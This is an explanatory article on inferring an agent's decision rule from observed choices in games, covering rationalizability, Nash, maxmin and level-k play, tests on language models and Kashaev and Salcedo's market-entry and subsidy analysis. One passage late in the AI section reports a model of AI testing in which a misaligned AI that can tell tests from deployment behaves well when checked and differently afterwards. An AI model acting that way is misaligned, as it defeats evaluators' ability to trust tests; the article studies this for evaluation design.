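# Inferring an AI agent's decision rule from its observed choices

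## Decision rules, payoffs and what choices can show

A decision rule is how an agent turns its payoffs, and its beliefs about what others will do, into a choice. Two agents with identical payoffs can follow different rules. For example, one may act on its best guess about what a rival will do, while the other prepares for the worst the rival could do. An observer sees only the choices, and perhaps some of the circumstances around them, and must infer the rule. Economists have long faced this problem with firms and with people in laboratory experiments, and it now arises with AI agents too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe algorithms that already set prices on digital platforms, and agents that may come to shop and bargain for people. They add that developers train these agents to optimise something, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The observer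 may therefore not know the payoffs either.

### Games, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. One player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. The cell where the chosen row and column meet lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

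A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. It may differ from the money at stake or the score an experimenter or programmer wrote down. If Row cares what happens to Column, Row's payoffs include that.

Row usually has some belief about Column, which assigns a probability to each of Column's actions. An action is a best response to that belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff, meaning the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. One action strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the other player does. A mixed strategy, which is a random draw among actions with fixed probabilities, can dominate an action in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) states that in a two-player game, an action is strictly dominated exactly when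 it is not a best response to any belief.

### Five decision rules

*Rationalizable play* means choosing an action that survives repeated deletion of actions that are never a best response. The following game, in which Ann chooses the row and Bob the column, has the same pattern as one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with different payoffs:

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 5, 5 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
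| **y** | 2, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **z** | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 6, 2 |

For Bob, l has a higher payoff than r in every row, so we eliminate r. Ann's only reason to choose z was its payoff of 6 against r. Without r, x has a higher payoff for her than z in both remaining columns, so we eliminate z too. We can't eliminate anything else, because x is Ann's best response to l, y is her best response to c, and each of Bob's remaining choices is likewise a best response to one of Ann's. The procedure describes players who are rational, believe each other to be rational, believe that the other believes this, and so on.

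*Nash equilibrium* is a stricter condition. It is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In Ann and Bob's game, (x, l) and (y, c) are equilibria. The pair (x, c) is not, because Ann chose x expecting l and Bob chose c expecting y. Each had a sensible reason, but each was wrong about what the other would play. Equilibrium play is always rationalizable, as *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, 2008) notes, but rationalizable play is often not an equilibrium. Ann's choice alone can't show whether she is following an equilibrium here, because x and y each belong to one. An observer can still describe a single agent as playing its part in an equilibrium, whatever the other player does.

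*Maxmin play* means choosing the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. A maxmin player needs no belief about the other player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) remarks that this makes most sense in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a rational opponent tries to keep the player's payoff low. In other games, the opponent may be happy for the player to do well.

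*Joint-payoff play* means doing one's part in the outcome with the highest total payoff across players. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, call it collusive and have in mind firms that compensate each other through transfers the researcher doesn't observe. It is the only one of the five rules that requires payoffs on a common scale, because it adds one player's payoff to another's.

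*Level-k play* starts from a level-0 player who does not reason about others, and whom researchers often model as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to that random play by picking the action with the highest average payoff across the opponent's actions. A level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and higher levels continue the pattern. Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, calls this reasoning "anchored" because it starts from one fixed guess about level-0 play. Rationalizable play is "unanchored" because it can start from any belief. A given level therefore typically predicts a single action where rationalizability allows several.

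### Three small games

In the prisoner's dilemma each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives Row a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to any belief about what Column will do, it has the better worst case, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Every self-interested rule leads Row to defect, so observing more defections would not help tell these rules apart.

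Cooperation would be more informative, but it would not identify the decision rule. A joint-payoff player cooperates because 3 + 3 is the largest sum in the table. An ordinary best-responder whose true payoff is the sum of the two listed numbers also cooperates. For that player, cooperating yields 6 if the other player cooperates and 4 if the other defects, while defecting yields 4 or 2, so cooperation dominates. Both players make the same choices, so we can't tell from those choices whether concern for others is part of the rule or the payoffs.

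A third explanation, which philosophers still dispute, is that Row treats its own choice as evidence of Column's. Suppose Row thinks Column reasons so similarly that the two will make the same choice with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting 4(1 − p) + p, so cooperating is worth more when p exceeds two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that Row's choice does not cause Column's, so Row should defect anyway. The usual claim that no rational player picks a dominated action assumes that players treat their choices as independent, which is questionable when an agent plays against a copy of itself.

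The stag hunt separates the rules slightly better. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this stag hunt, hare guarantees 3, while stag yields 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. A maxmin player hunts hare. A best-responder also hunts hare if it thinks the chance of the other player hunting stag is below three quarters, and hunts stag if it thinks the chance is higher. Both players hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting stag. A choice of hare is therefore consistent with maxmin, rationalizable and Nash play. Among these three rules, a choice of stag excludes only maxmin.

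Watching both hunters many times can show that they are not playing an equilibrium. Besides the equilibria in which both hunt stag or both hunt hare, there is one in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4, which makes stag and hare equally good for the other. The hunters then choose differently 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 of the time, and no blend of the three equilibria produces a higher rate. If they chose differently in half of a long run of hunts, an observer who was sure of the payoffs could reject equilibrium but not rationalizable play, which allows any rate.

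The third game does what the other two could not:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

T gives Row a payoff of 1 whatever Column does, while B gives 2 against L and 0 against R. A maxmin player therefore chooses T. But L is dominant for Column, and a Row player who knows this will expect L and choose B. Deleting R and then T leaves only (B, L), which is also the only Nash equilibrium, so Row plays B under both rationalizability and Nash equilibrium.

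With the remaining rules added, the predictions for Row are:

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizable | defect | stag or hare | B |
| Nash | defect | stag or hare | B |
| Maxmin | defect | hare | T |
| Joint-payoff | cooperate | stag | B |
| Level 1 | defect | hare | T or B (a tie) |
| Level 2 | defect | hare | B |

Suppose an agent defects, hunts hare and chooses T. These choices fit both maxmin and level 1, because T and B have the same average payoff and a level-1 player is indifferent between them. If B's payoff against L is raised from 2 to 3, B averages 1.5 and T averages 1, so a level-1 player would choose B and a maxmin player would still choose T. The rows for rationalizable and Nash play are identical, so no choices Row makes in these games could distinguish those two rules.

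### "Consistent with" and "identified"

Data are consistent with a decision rule if the rule could have produced them. They identify the rule if it is the only candidate that could have produced them. Kashaev and Salcedo observe that the usual tests in economics check only whether a rule such as Nash equilibrium could have generated the data. They study the harder question of whether it did, and call a rule discernible if it can explain the data only when it produced them. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data are observationally equivalent, and collecting more of the same data will not separate them.

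Kline makes the same distinction for steps of reasoning. A player who uses two steps may choose an action that someone using one step, or none, could also have chosen, so the action is consistent with all three depths.

Every identification result holds relative to a list of candidate rules, which comes from theory or prior knowledge. Kline points out that for any record of play, infinitely many rules match it perfectly but differ in games nobody has observed. Such rules are trivial to construct by copying the recorded choices and filling in the rest at will. Without some restriction on the candidates, an observer would have to watch the agent in every possible game to identify its rule.

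In the third game, T is consistent with maxmin play, but it is also the best response for any Row player who puts the probability of L below one half. Such a player is rational but doubts that Column is. In the terms of Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, T is "level-1 rational" (a best response to something Column might do) and is eliminated only in the second round, when Row must assume that Column is rational. An observer who reads T as caution has therefore assumed that Row trusts Column to play rationally. That assumption may be fair for a human subject who has the payoff table, but for a language model it is a guess.

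An agent may also not follow a single rule. Kline's model allows each person to use different rules on different occasions, and Kline fitted it to data from an experiment with two-player guessing games. The most common type, about 44% of subjects, used no steps of unanchored reasoning about 49% of the time, one step about 31% of the time, and level-k or Nash play the rest of the time. Within one game, such switching can be indistinguishable from a population in which each person sticks to one rule, so Kline observes each subject in several games.

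### What an observer of a trained agent can control

A trained agent carries out a policy, a complete map from situations to actions, and an observer can probe that map in ways that are impossible with a firm. The simplest way is to present the same situation repeatedly. *General Social Agents* (2025) put each of 20 games to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 150 times, with randomness in the sampling left on. *FAIRGAME* (2025) collected 72,000 decisions from language models in repeated games, varying the language of the instructions, whether agents were told to be "cooperative" or "selfish", and whether they were told the number of rounds.

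Resetting the agent between plays matters as much as repeating the game. People learn as they play, so Kline has to assume that they don't. Under that assumption, he shows that one subject playing one game a thousand times is mathematically the same as a thousand subjects of one type playing it once. An observer who restarts a frozen agent before each play, with no memory of earlier plays, comes close to meeting the assumption by design. Kline also warns that identification stays hard when one game is repeated. More plays give a more precise estimate of how often the agent hunts hare, but they can't distinguish a maxmin player from a level-1 player, because both hunt hare every time.

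The observer's main advantage is being able to design the games. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each listed option without any reasoning text. They generated 210 games with three actions per player, in which repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single outcome. Jev always played as Row, against a Column player described as rational and informed. In some games the equilibrium action also had the highest average payoff, so a level-1 player would choose correctly by luck. In others, which the researchers call misleading, a different action had the highest average payoff.

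Jev mostly chose the equilibrium action when it also had the highest average payoff or when Row had a dominant action. In the misleading games, Jev chose the equilibrium action about a third of the time, no better than chance, and usually took the action with the highest average payoff instead. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of reasoning steps a game required made no detectable difference. Of the simple rules they fitted to Jev's probabilities, scoring actions by average payoff fitted best, so Jev behaved like a noisy level-1 player.

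One of their misleading games shows why so many were needed. Column's action Z is dominant, and Row's best reply to it is B, which gives Row a payoff of 83. Jev gave B a probability of 0.13 and C a probability of 0.79. Choosing C is consistent with level-1 play, because C's average payoff is 77.7 against 46.3 for B. A maxmin player would also choose C, because its worst payoff is 62, compared with 2 for B and at most 12 for A. This game alone therefore cannot show which rule Jev followed, and the case for level 1 rests on the fit across the whole set of games.

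The researchers also changed what Jev knew. When they added a line stating Column's action, Jev chose the best response in 98% of the misleading games. When they asked Jev in a separate call what Column would do, it was right 90% of the time, but its own choices were no better in the games where it had predicted correctly (32% right) than in those where it had not (35%). Feeding the prediction back in a second call raised accuracy to 94%, and when the prediction was wrong, Jev chose the best response to it in 24 of 26 calls. The same model looks like a level 1 player when called once and a level 2 player when called twice. Which rule the agent follows therefore depends on what the observer counts as the agent, since a system that calls a model several times may follow a rule that the model alone does not.

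This result bears on another method, asking the agent what it believes. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scored language model agents at every decision in games with hidden information. It compared their choices with a computed policy very close to equilibrium, and separately checked whether each action was a best response to the agent's stated belief. In principle, this distinguishes an agent that misjudges its opponent from one that chooses badly given its own judgment. This works only if the stated belief was the one behind the choice, and in Jev's case it evidently was not.

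The order of the options shifted Jev's probabilities, so Yang and colleagues averaged each decision over several orders. A rule defined on payoffs can't account for this effect, and an observer who skips the averaging may mistake a tendency to choose the first option listed for a strategy.

An observer cannot control what the agent values or whether it treats a designed game like a real one. The observer can write "83" in a payoff cell but cannot make the agent care about it, and the earlier example of the cooperator shows how a different payoff can look like a different rule. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI. In the simplest version, the AI gets nothing if the evaluator declines to deploy it, and gets its preferred outcome if it can act freely once deployed. An AI that can tell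 testing from deployment then has a reason to behave well in the test and differently afterwards. A well-designed test leaves the AI unable to tell, which also means that the deployed AI cannot remember having passed. If the AI can tell, the test shows how it plays when it thinks someone is checking, and it may use a different rule elsewhere.

### Why the rule matters

A record of an agent's past choices is enough to predict what it will do in situations it has faced before, but once something changes, the prediction depends on its decision rule. Suppose an agent has hunted hare in every recorded stag hunt, and the payoff for hunting stag together then rises from 4 to 10. A level-1 player now expects an average of 5 from stag and switches to it. A maxmin player stays with hare because the worst case for stag is still 0. The old record supports both predictions equally, but anyone planning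 around this agent has to choose between them.

A decision rule can also be applied to settings where no choices have been observed. Kashaev and Salcedo note that Nash equilibrium is well defined for both two and three players, while observed frequencies from a two-player game reveal little about what happens when a third joins. But a wrong rule can be applied just as easily. In their example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market, equilibrium play and a cautious rule can fit the same data perfectly. A policymaker who assumes equilibrium will conclude that a certain entry subsidy must reduce the number of markets that no firm serves. If the firms are cautious, however, the subsidy can increase that number.

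## Two firms entering a market, where caution and equilibrium look the same

Kashaev and Salcedo begin with an entry game small enough to solve by hand. Two firms decide at the same moment whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing, and a firm that enters earns

η(1 − r) − e

where r is 1 if the rival also enters and 0 if it does not. Entering alone therefore pays η − e, and entering alongside the rival pays −e. The number η (eta) is the same for both firms in every market and measures how much a firm loses to competition. The shock e differs across firms and markets. It works like a cost, but it can be negative, and then entry pays even against a rival.

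Both firms know η and both shocks, but the observer sees only how often both firms enter, only firm 1 enters, only firm 2 enters, or neither does.

### Where the two rules part

A firm with a shock below 0 enters whatever its rival does, and a firm with a shock above η stays out whatever its rival does. A firm in between wants to enter only if the rival stays out. On a graph with e1 on one axis and e2 on the other, lines at 0 and η mark out nine regions:

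| | e2 below 0 | e2 between 0 and η | e2 above η |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e1 below 0** | both enter | firm 1 enters | firm 1 enters |
| **e1 between 0 and η** | firm 2 enters | contested | firm 1 enters |
| **e1 above η** | firm 2 enters | firm 2 enters | neither enters |

Outside the central square, only one outcome is rationalizable. For example, if e1 is in the middle range and e2 is above η, firm 1 can work out that firm 2 will stay out, so firm 1 enters. In the central square, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and all four outcomes are rationalizable.

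In a pure Nash equilibrium, where neither firm randomises, exactly one firm enters a contested market. Either firm could be the entrant, so Kashaev and Salcedo assume it is the more profitable one, which has the lower shock. Their alternative to equilibrium is a rule they call strategic ambiguity aversion. A firm in a contested market could lose e by entering but is certain to get 0 by staying out, so a cautious firm stays out. If both firms are cautious, neither enters, although either could have made a profit by entering alone.

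This cautious rule comes from Mass (2020), *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*. It deletes every strategy that is not rationalizable, then applies maxmin to those that remain. In one of Mass's examples, a sender leaves a package at A, B or C, and a receiver must send one or two drivers to find it. Suppose the package is worth 10 to the receiver, a driver to A or B costs 1, and a driver to C costs 12. Under plain maxmin, the receiver sends a single driver to A or B, because sending drivers to both would lose 2 rather than 1 if the package were at C. But collecting from C costs more than the package is worth, so no rational receiver sends a driver there, and a sender who wants the package found never leaves it there. With C ruled out, sending drivers to both A and B guarantees 10 − 2 = 8.

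In the entry game, the two kinds of caution differ when one shock is in the middle range and the other is above η. A plain maxmin firm in the middle range stays out because it guards against entry by a rival that would never enter, while a firm following Mass's rule enters. Mass proves that this rule always selects a rationalizable strategy, so an observer who knows only that a firm's play is rationalizable cannot rule out caution.

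### Matching the frequencies

Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the observer knows this. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a shock is below x. Both firms enter when both shocks are negative, which happens in 25% of markets under either rule.

Under Nash play neither firm enters only when both shocks exceed η, which has probability (1 − Φ(η))². Under caution the contested square goes unserved too, which adds (Φ(η) − ½)². The two rules leave the same share of markets unserved when

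(1 − Φ(η_Nash))² = (1 − Φ(η_cautious))² + (Φ(η_cautious) − ½)²

Cautious firms with η = 0.84 have Φ(η) of about 0.80, so the right-hand side is 0.20² + 0.30² = 0.13. Nash firms with η = 0.36 have Φ(η) of about 0.64, and (1 − 0.64)² is also about 0.13. In either case, both firms enter in 25% of markets, neither enters in 13%, and only one enters in the remaining 62%. Because the firms are symmetric, each is the sole entrant in 31% of markets. The two explanations are therefore observationally equivalent.

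Kashaev and Salcedo prove that the match holds for any shock distribution, not just the bell curve, that has positive density everywhere and treats the two firms alike. Nash firms leave fewer markets unserved than cautious firms with the same positive η, because one Nash firm enters each contested market. If the Nash firms' η is 0 instead, they leave more markets unserved than those cautious firms, because no market with two positive shocks gets an entrant. The Nash firms' unserved share changes smoothly with their η, so some value between 0 and the cautious firms' η gives an exact match.

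If the observer knew that η was 0.84, the two rules would be easy to tell apart, because Nash firms would leave only 4% of markets unserved. When η is unknown, a different value of η can account for the difference between the rules. The share of markets with two entrants is 25% under both rules, and symmetry fixes the split between the firms, so the observer has only the unserved share from which to infer both η and the rule, and it cannot determine both. In this example, the observer knows everything about the payoff formula except one number. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's reward has much less information to work with.

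Some frequencies would still distinguish caution from Nash play. With normal shocks, the unserved share under caution falls as η rises from 0, reaches a minimum of 12.5% when Φ(η) = ¾, and then rises as the contested square grows. Under Nash play it keeps falling towards zero. An observer who found 5% of markets unserved could therefore reject caution, provided the assumption about the shocks was right. Plain maxmin firms would enter only when their own shock was negative, so each of the four outcomes would occur in 25% of markets whatever the value of η. Nash firms with η = 0 produce the same frequencies, so an observer who assumed Nash play would wrongly conclude that competition did no harm.

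### A subsidy that backfires

A policymaker wants fewer unserved markets and offers firm 1 a payment τ for entering any market that firm 2 does not enter. Firm 1 now earns η + τ − e1 when it enters alone, so it rules out entry only when its shock exceeds η + τ.

Under pure Nash play, the subsidy can only help, because it reduces the number of markets where both firms are sure to stay out, and every other market gets an entrant.

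If the firms are cautious, the subsidy also makes more markets contested. Suppose η is 0.84, τ is 0.5, firm 1's shock is 1.0 and firm 2's is 0.3. Without the subsidy, firm 1 would lose money even alone, so firm 2 knows it will stay out and enters for a profit of 0.54. With the subsidy, firm 1 would earn 0.34 alone, so firm 2 can no longer rule out its entry. If both entered, firm 1 would lose 1.0 and firm 2 would lose 0.3, so both stay out. The market loses its only supplier, and the policymaker pays no subsidy.

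The subsidy changes the outcome only in markets where firm 1's shock lies between η and η + τ. In a fraction 1 − Φ(η) of these, firm 2 stays out with or without the subsidy, and the market gains firm 1. In a fraction Φ(η) − ½, firm 2 enters without the subsidy but not with it. The number of unserved markets rises when the second fraction is larger than the first, which happens when Φ(η) > ¾, or η is above about 0.67. The size of the subsidy affects how much this number changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

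Since the unserved share under caution first falls and then rises with η, a second cautious explanation, with η = 0.53, fits the original frequencies equally well. A subsidy of 0.5 has these effects:

| Explanation | Unserved before | Unserved after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, η = 0.36 | 13% | 7% |
| Cautious, η = 0.53 | 13% | 12% |
| Cautious, η = 0.84 | 13% | 14% |

So even an observer who knew the firms were cautious could not tell from these frequencies whether the subsidy would help. A policymaker who assumed Nash play would also underestimate the cost of competition, by more than half if the true value were 0.84.

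Firm 1 forfeits this subsidy if firm 2 enters, which is an unusual condition, but a lump sum for any firm that enters, which governments use more often, can also backfire. Kashaev and Salcedo model the lump sum as a constant α added to the profit from entering, and show that it can backfire when α is low enough and η is high enough. For example, suppose a firm earns 0.5 − e if it enters alone and −2 − e if its rival enters too. Cautious firms then leave 54% of markets unserved, and a lump sum of 0.2 raises this to 58%. More firms consider entering with the lump sum, but few of them would make a profit if the rival also entered.

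The optimistic Nash prediction assumes that firms play pure equilibria. But a contested market also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm enters with some probability and sometimes neither does. So even in equilibrium, a market that firm 2 was certain to serve before the subsidy could go unserved after it.

Even among pure equilibria, the observer may not know which one the firms will settle on. In this game, the choice of equilibrium affects which firm serves a market but not whether any firm does. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, found a similar result in a model where two firms enter and leave a market over time. They simulated entry subsidies with all payoffs known. When several stable equilibria were possible after the subsidy, the share of time with both firms active was almost always the same in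 each, but the share of time that firm 1 was active typically differed by about 80 percentage points. An observer who knows both the payoffs and the general rule may therefore still be unable to predict a large part of the outcome.

### Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

An observer might try to dismiss caution as implausible, and some evidence from people supports this. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, asked subjects what sure payment they would accept in place of each action in two games, and compared the answers with those for lotteries. The median subject was optimistic in the market-entry game, giving extra weight to the better outcome, but pessimistic in the stag hunt. Caution in one game is therefore a poor guide to caution in another, and students playing for a few euros may not behave like firms.

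Language models may be more cautious. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. With reasoning switched on, it strongly preferred the known odds. When the experimenters stated all the odds, it chose the option with the higher expected value. A rival's entry decision comes with no stated odds, so a model like this could well stay out of contested markets. But caution about gambles may not carry over to rivals, since Bruttel and colleagues' subjects were more optimistic in the entry game than in lotteries with unknown odds. Caution is therefore a serious candidate for such an agent's decision rule, but this evidence doesn't show that the agent follows it.

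A safer course is to keep every explanation that fits and report the full range of predictions. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) develops a general method that takes all the payoff values the data allow, works out every outcome that could follow from each, and can also let the players' rule change along with the policy. The range can be very wide. If the observer assumes only that play is rationalizable, the frequencies above fit even η = 10, with firms leaving about half of the contested markets unserved. Rationalizability doesn't determine what happens in those markets after the subsidy, so the unserved share could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 25%.

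Narrowing that range takes either stronger assumptions or different data. If some markets in the record already had the subsidy, the observer could look at what happened there. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) shows when this kind of extrapolation is valid for firms in equilibrium. The policy must change only a part of payoffs that all the firms can observe, and must keep it within the range already seen in the data. Firms must also keep choosing among equilibria in the same way wherever the set of equilibria is unchanged. Canen and Song used the method to predict which airlines would enter routes after the 2014 repeal of a law restricting flights from Dallas Love Field, and the predictions were good for Southwest and United.

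In Kashaev and Salcedo's opening example, the observer has no such variation to use because every market follows the same payoff formula and the shocks are hidden. They solve this by adding payoff shifters, which are observed circumstances that make entry more or less profitable for one firm at a time.

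## A test that separates the rules by changing payoffs

In the entry example, the share of unserved markets was not enough to identify both η and the rule. Payoff shifters supply the missing information. *Testing Collusion and Cooperation in Binary Choice Games* (Xie, 2023) treats a market's distance from Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas as a variable that shifts Walmart's payoff but not Kmart's. If a shifter makes a market attractive enough to one firm, that firm will almost certainly enter, and the observer can see how the other firm responds. Kashaev and Salcedo prove that, under strong assumptions, the observer can recover both the payoffs and the rule from such responses.

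### Payoffs with a shifter

Kashaev and Salcedo write firm i's payoff as

y_i(α + βz_i − e_i)

where y_i is 1 if the firm enters and 0 if it stays out. The shifter z_i is visible to the observer, β measures how much the firm cares about it, and e_i is the hidden shock. The number α depends on the rival. It equals α_out if the rival stays out and α_in if the rival enters. The difference δ_i = α_in − α_out is the effect of the rival's entry on firm i, and it is negative when competition hurts. In the earlier game, α_out was η, α_in was 0, and δ was −η for both firms.

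Their main result depends on four assumptions. The first is that the shifters have full support, meaning they can take any combination of real values, and that β is not zero. The second is that each firm's shock follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the shifters are, although the two firms' shocks may be correlated. Fixing the variance sets the unit of measurement, so a δ of −1 is a loss of one standard deviation of the shock.

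The third assumption is the exclusion restriction. Let v_i = βz_i − e_i, the part of the payoff that combines the shifter and the shock. Firms' choices may depend on v_1 and v_2, but not on how much of each comes from the shifter and how much from the shock. A distant firm with unusually low costs and a nearby firm with ordinary costs must behave alike if their payoffs are the same. The fourth assumption is that play is rationalizable. Kashaev and Salcedo later relax this assumption to allow maxmin and joint-payoff play.

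### When the rival is certain to enter

Suppose firm 2's shifter is so favourable that firm 2 enters whatever firm 1 does. To keep the formulas short, let β be 1.

Suppose firm 2's shifter is so favourable that it certainly enters. If firm 1's play is rationalizable, firm 1 predicts this and enters only if α_in + z_1 − e_1 is positive, which has probability Φ(α_in + z_1). If firm 2's shifter is so unfavourable that it certainly stays out, firm 1 enters with probability Φ(α_out + z_1).

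A joint-payoff firm also counts its entry's effect on firm 2's payoff. If firm 2 is in the market regardless, firm 1 earns α_in + z_1 − e_1 by entering and changes firm 2's payoff by δ_2, so it enters with probability Φ(α_out + δ_1 + δ_2 + z_1). If firm 2 is out, firm 1's entry doesn't affect firm 2's payoff, and firm 1 enters with probability Φ(α_out + z_1).

A maxmin firm compares 0 with the worse of its two possible payoffs from entering. Firm 2's incentives don't affect this comparison, so firm 1 enters equally often in both situations.

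Let P_in be firm i's entry probability when its rival is certain to enter, and P_out the probability when its rival is certain to stay out. Kashaev and Salcedo compare them with the statistic

t_i = Φ⁻¹(P_in) − Φ⁻¹(P_out)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the payoff threshold behind it. The firm's own shifter cancels out. What remains is δ_i under rationalizable play, δ_1 + δ_2 for both firms under joint-payoff play, and 0 under maxmin play. With δ_1 = −1, δ_2 = −2, α_out = 0 and the firm's own shifter at 0, the predictions are:

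| Rule | Firm | Enters if rival surely out | Enters if rival surely in | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizable | 1 | 0.5 | 0.159 | −1 |
| Rationalizable | 2 | 0.5 | 0.023 | −2 |
| Joint-payoff | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | −3 |
| Maxmin | 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Maxmin | 2 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0 |

If β is unknown, the observer can find it by varying the firm's own shifter while the rival is certain to stay out. Suppose the firm enters 50% of the time at z_i = 0 and 84% of the time at z_i = 2. Raising the shifter by 2 moves the threshold by one standard deviation, so β is 0.5. This method works the same way under all three rules.

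The statistic also resolves the tie between cautious firms with η = 0.84 and Nash firms with η = 0.36. When the rival is certain to enter, both kinds of firm enter half the time. When it is certain to stay out, the cautious firms enter 80% of the time and the Nash firms 64%, so t is −0.84 for the cautious firms and −0.36 for the Nash firms. Once the observer knows η, the share of unserved markets is enough to tell the two rules apart.

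Away from the extremes, rationalizability alone implies much less. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer derive bounds on how often each outcome can occur. With effects of −1 and −2 again, α_out and both shifters at 0, and independent shocks, both firms must enter in at least 0.4% of markets, where entry is dominant for each. They could enter in as many as 16.7% if both also entered every contested market. If the observer assumes only that each firm best-responds to something its rival might do, the upper bound rises to 25%. As one firm's shifter becomes more extreme, fewer markets are contested and the bounds converge. The observer can then recover the payoffs without knowing what happens in contested markets.

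### From payoffs to the rule

Even if we know the payoffs, we can't yet tell Nash play from other rationalizable play. In a contested market, both can produce all four outcomes, so they differ only in how often each may occur at given payoffs.

Suppose firm 1 would earn 0.5 by entering a contested market alone and firm 2 would earn 1, and that a rival's entry would reduce firm 1's profit by 1 and firm 2's by 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability one half, so both enter 25% of the time and neither enters 25% of the time. In each of the two pure equilibria, exactly one firm enters. However the firms alternate among these three equilibria, they leave the market unserved at most 25% of the time. Firms that always stay out of contested markets would leave it unserved every time.

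To apply this check, the observer needs what Kashaev and Salcedo call the distribution of play, h, which gives the probability of each outcome at each combination of payoffs. The observer can't see h directly because the shocks are hidden. At each setting of the shifters, the observer sees only an average of h over many possible shocks. Changing the shifters moves the range of payoffs that the average covers.

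The observer can recover the distribution of play from its averages over the shocks if the shocks are boundedly complete. Suppose two distributions of play, h and h′, fit the data equally well at every setting. Their difference then averages to zero at every setting. Bounded completeness means that the only bounded function with this property is zero, so h and h′ must be the same. Bell-curve shocks satisfy this condition. Shocks spread evenly over an interval of length 1 do not, because a sine wave that repeats once per unit of payoff averages to zero over every interval of that length. If firms' play followed such a pattern, the data would not show it.

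Kashaev and Salcedo can now define discernibility formally. Let θ stand for all the payoff parameters, and let S(θ) be the set of distributions of play that a rule S allows at those payoffs. The observer starts with a list of pairs (θ, h) that satisfy the assumptions. The rule S is discernible relative to that list if it contains no two pairs (θ, h) and (θ′, h′) for which

- h belongs to S(θ),
- h′ does not belong to S(θ′), and
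- both pairs predict the same outcome frequencies at almost every value of the observed covariates.

If S is discernible and generated the data, no other behaviour on the list can explain them.

To prove the theorem, suppose two pairs (θ, h) and (θ′, h′) predict the same data, but h belongs to S(θ) and h′ does not belong to S(θ′). Extreme shifters identify the payoffs, so θ = θ′, and completeness then gives h = h′. But h cannot both belong and not belong to S(θ), so no such pairs exist. Every rule stricter than rationalizability is therefore discernible, including Nash equilibrium. With more than two players, the observer makes the shifters of all but two players extreme enough that their choices are certain, then examines the remaining two players together.

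### Why known payoffs are not enough

Kashaev and Salcedo's Proposition 4.5 drops the exclusion restriction and assumes instead that the observer knows the payoff parameters exactly. Nash play is then no longer discernible from rationalizable play, except in the trivial case where the two rules make identical predictions.

The proof constructs an imitator of Nash play. The construction is easiest to see with two kinds of contested market, rich and poor. A firm that enters alone earns 0.9 in a rich market and 0.1 in a poor one, and if both firms enter, each earns 1 less than it would alone. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 0.9 in rich markets and 0.1 in poor ones, so neither enters in 1% of rich markets and 81% of poor ones. If the two kinds are equally common and the observer can't tell them apart, the observer sees no entry in 41% of contested markets.

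The imitators ignore whether a market is rich or poor. In both, the market goes unserved 41% of the time, both imitators enter 41% of the time, and each enters alone 9% of the time. These are also the overall frequencies under the mixed equilibrium. But no equilibrium leaves a rich market unserved more than 1% of the time, so the imitators are not playing Nash. Their play is still rationalizable, because every outcome is rationalizable in a contested market.

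Now suppose the shifters change so that three quarters of the contested markets are rich. Nash firms would leave 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 81% = 21% of them unserved, so imitators who still left 41% unserved could be distinguished from Nash firms. To keep up the imitation, they would have to switch to 21% in both kinds of market. The exclusion restriction forbids this because they would be changing their behavior in markets where their payoffs had not changed.

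### One agent and a statistic of zero

Kashaev and Salcedo's test compares two firms. Testing a single trained agent against a scripted opponent produces only one t statistic, and several explanations can fit any value of it.

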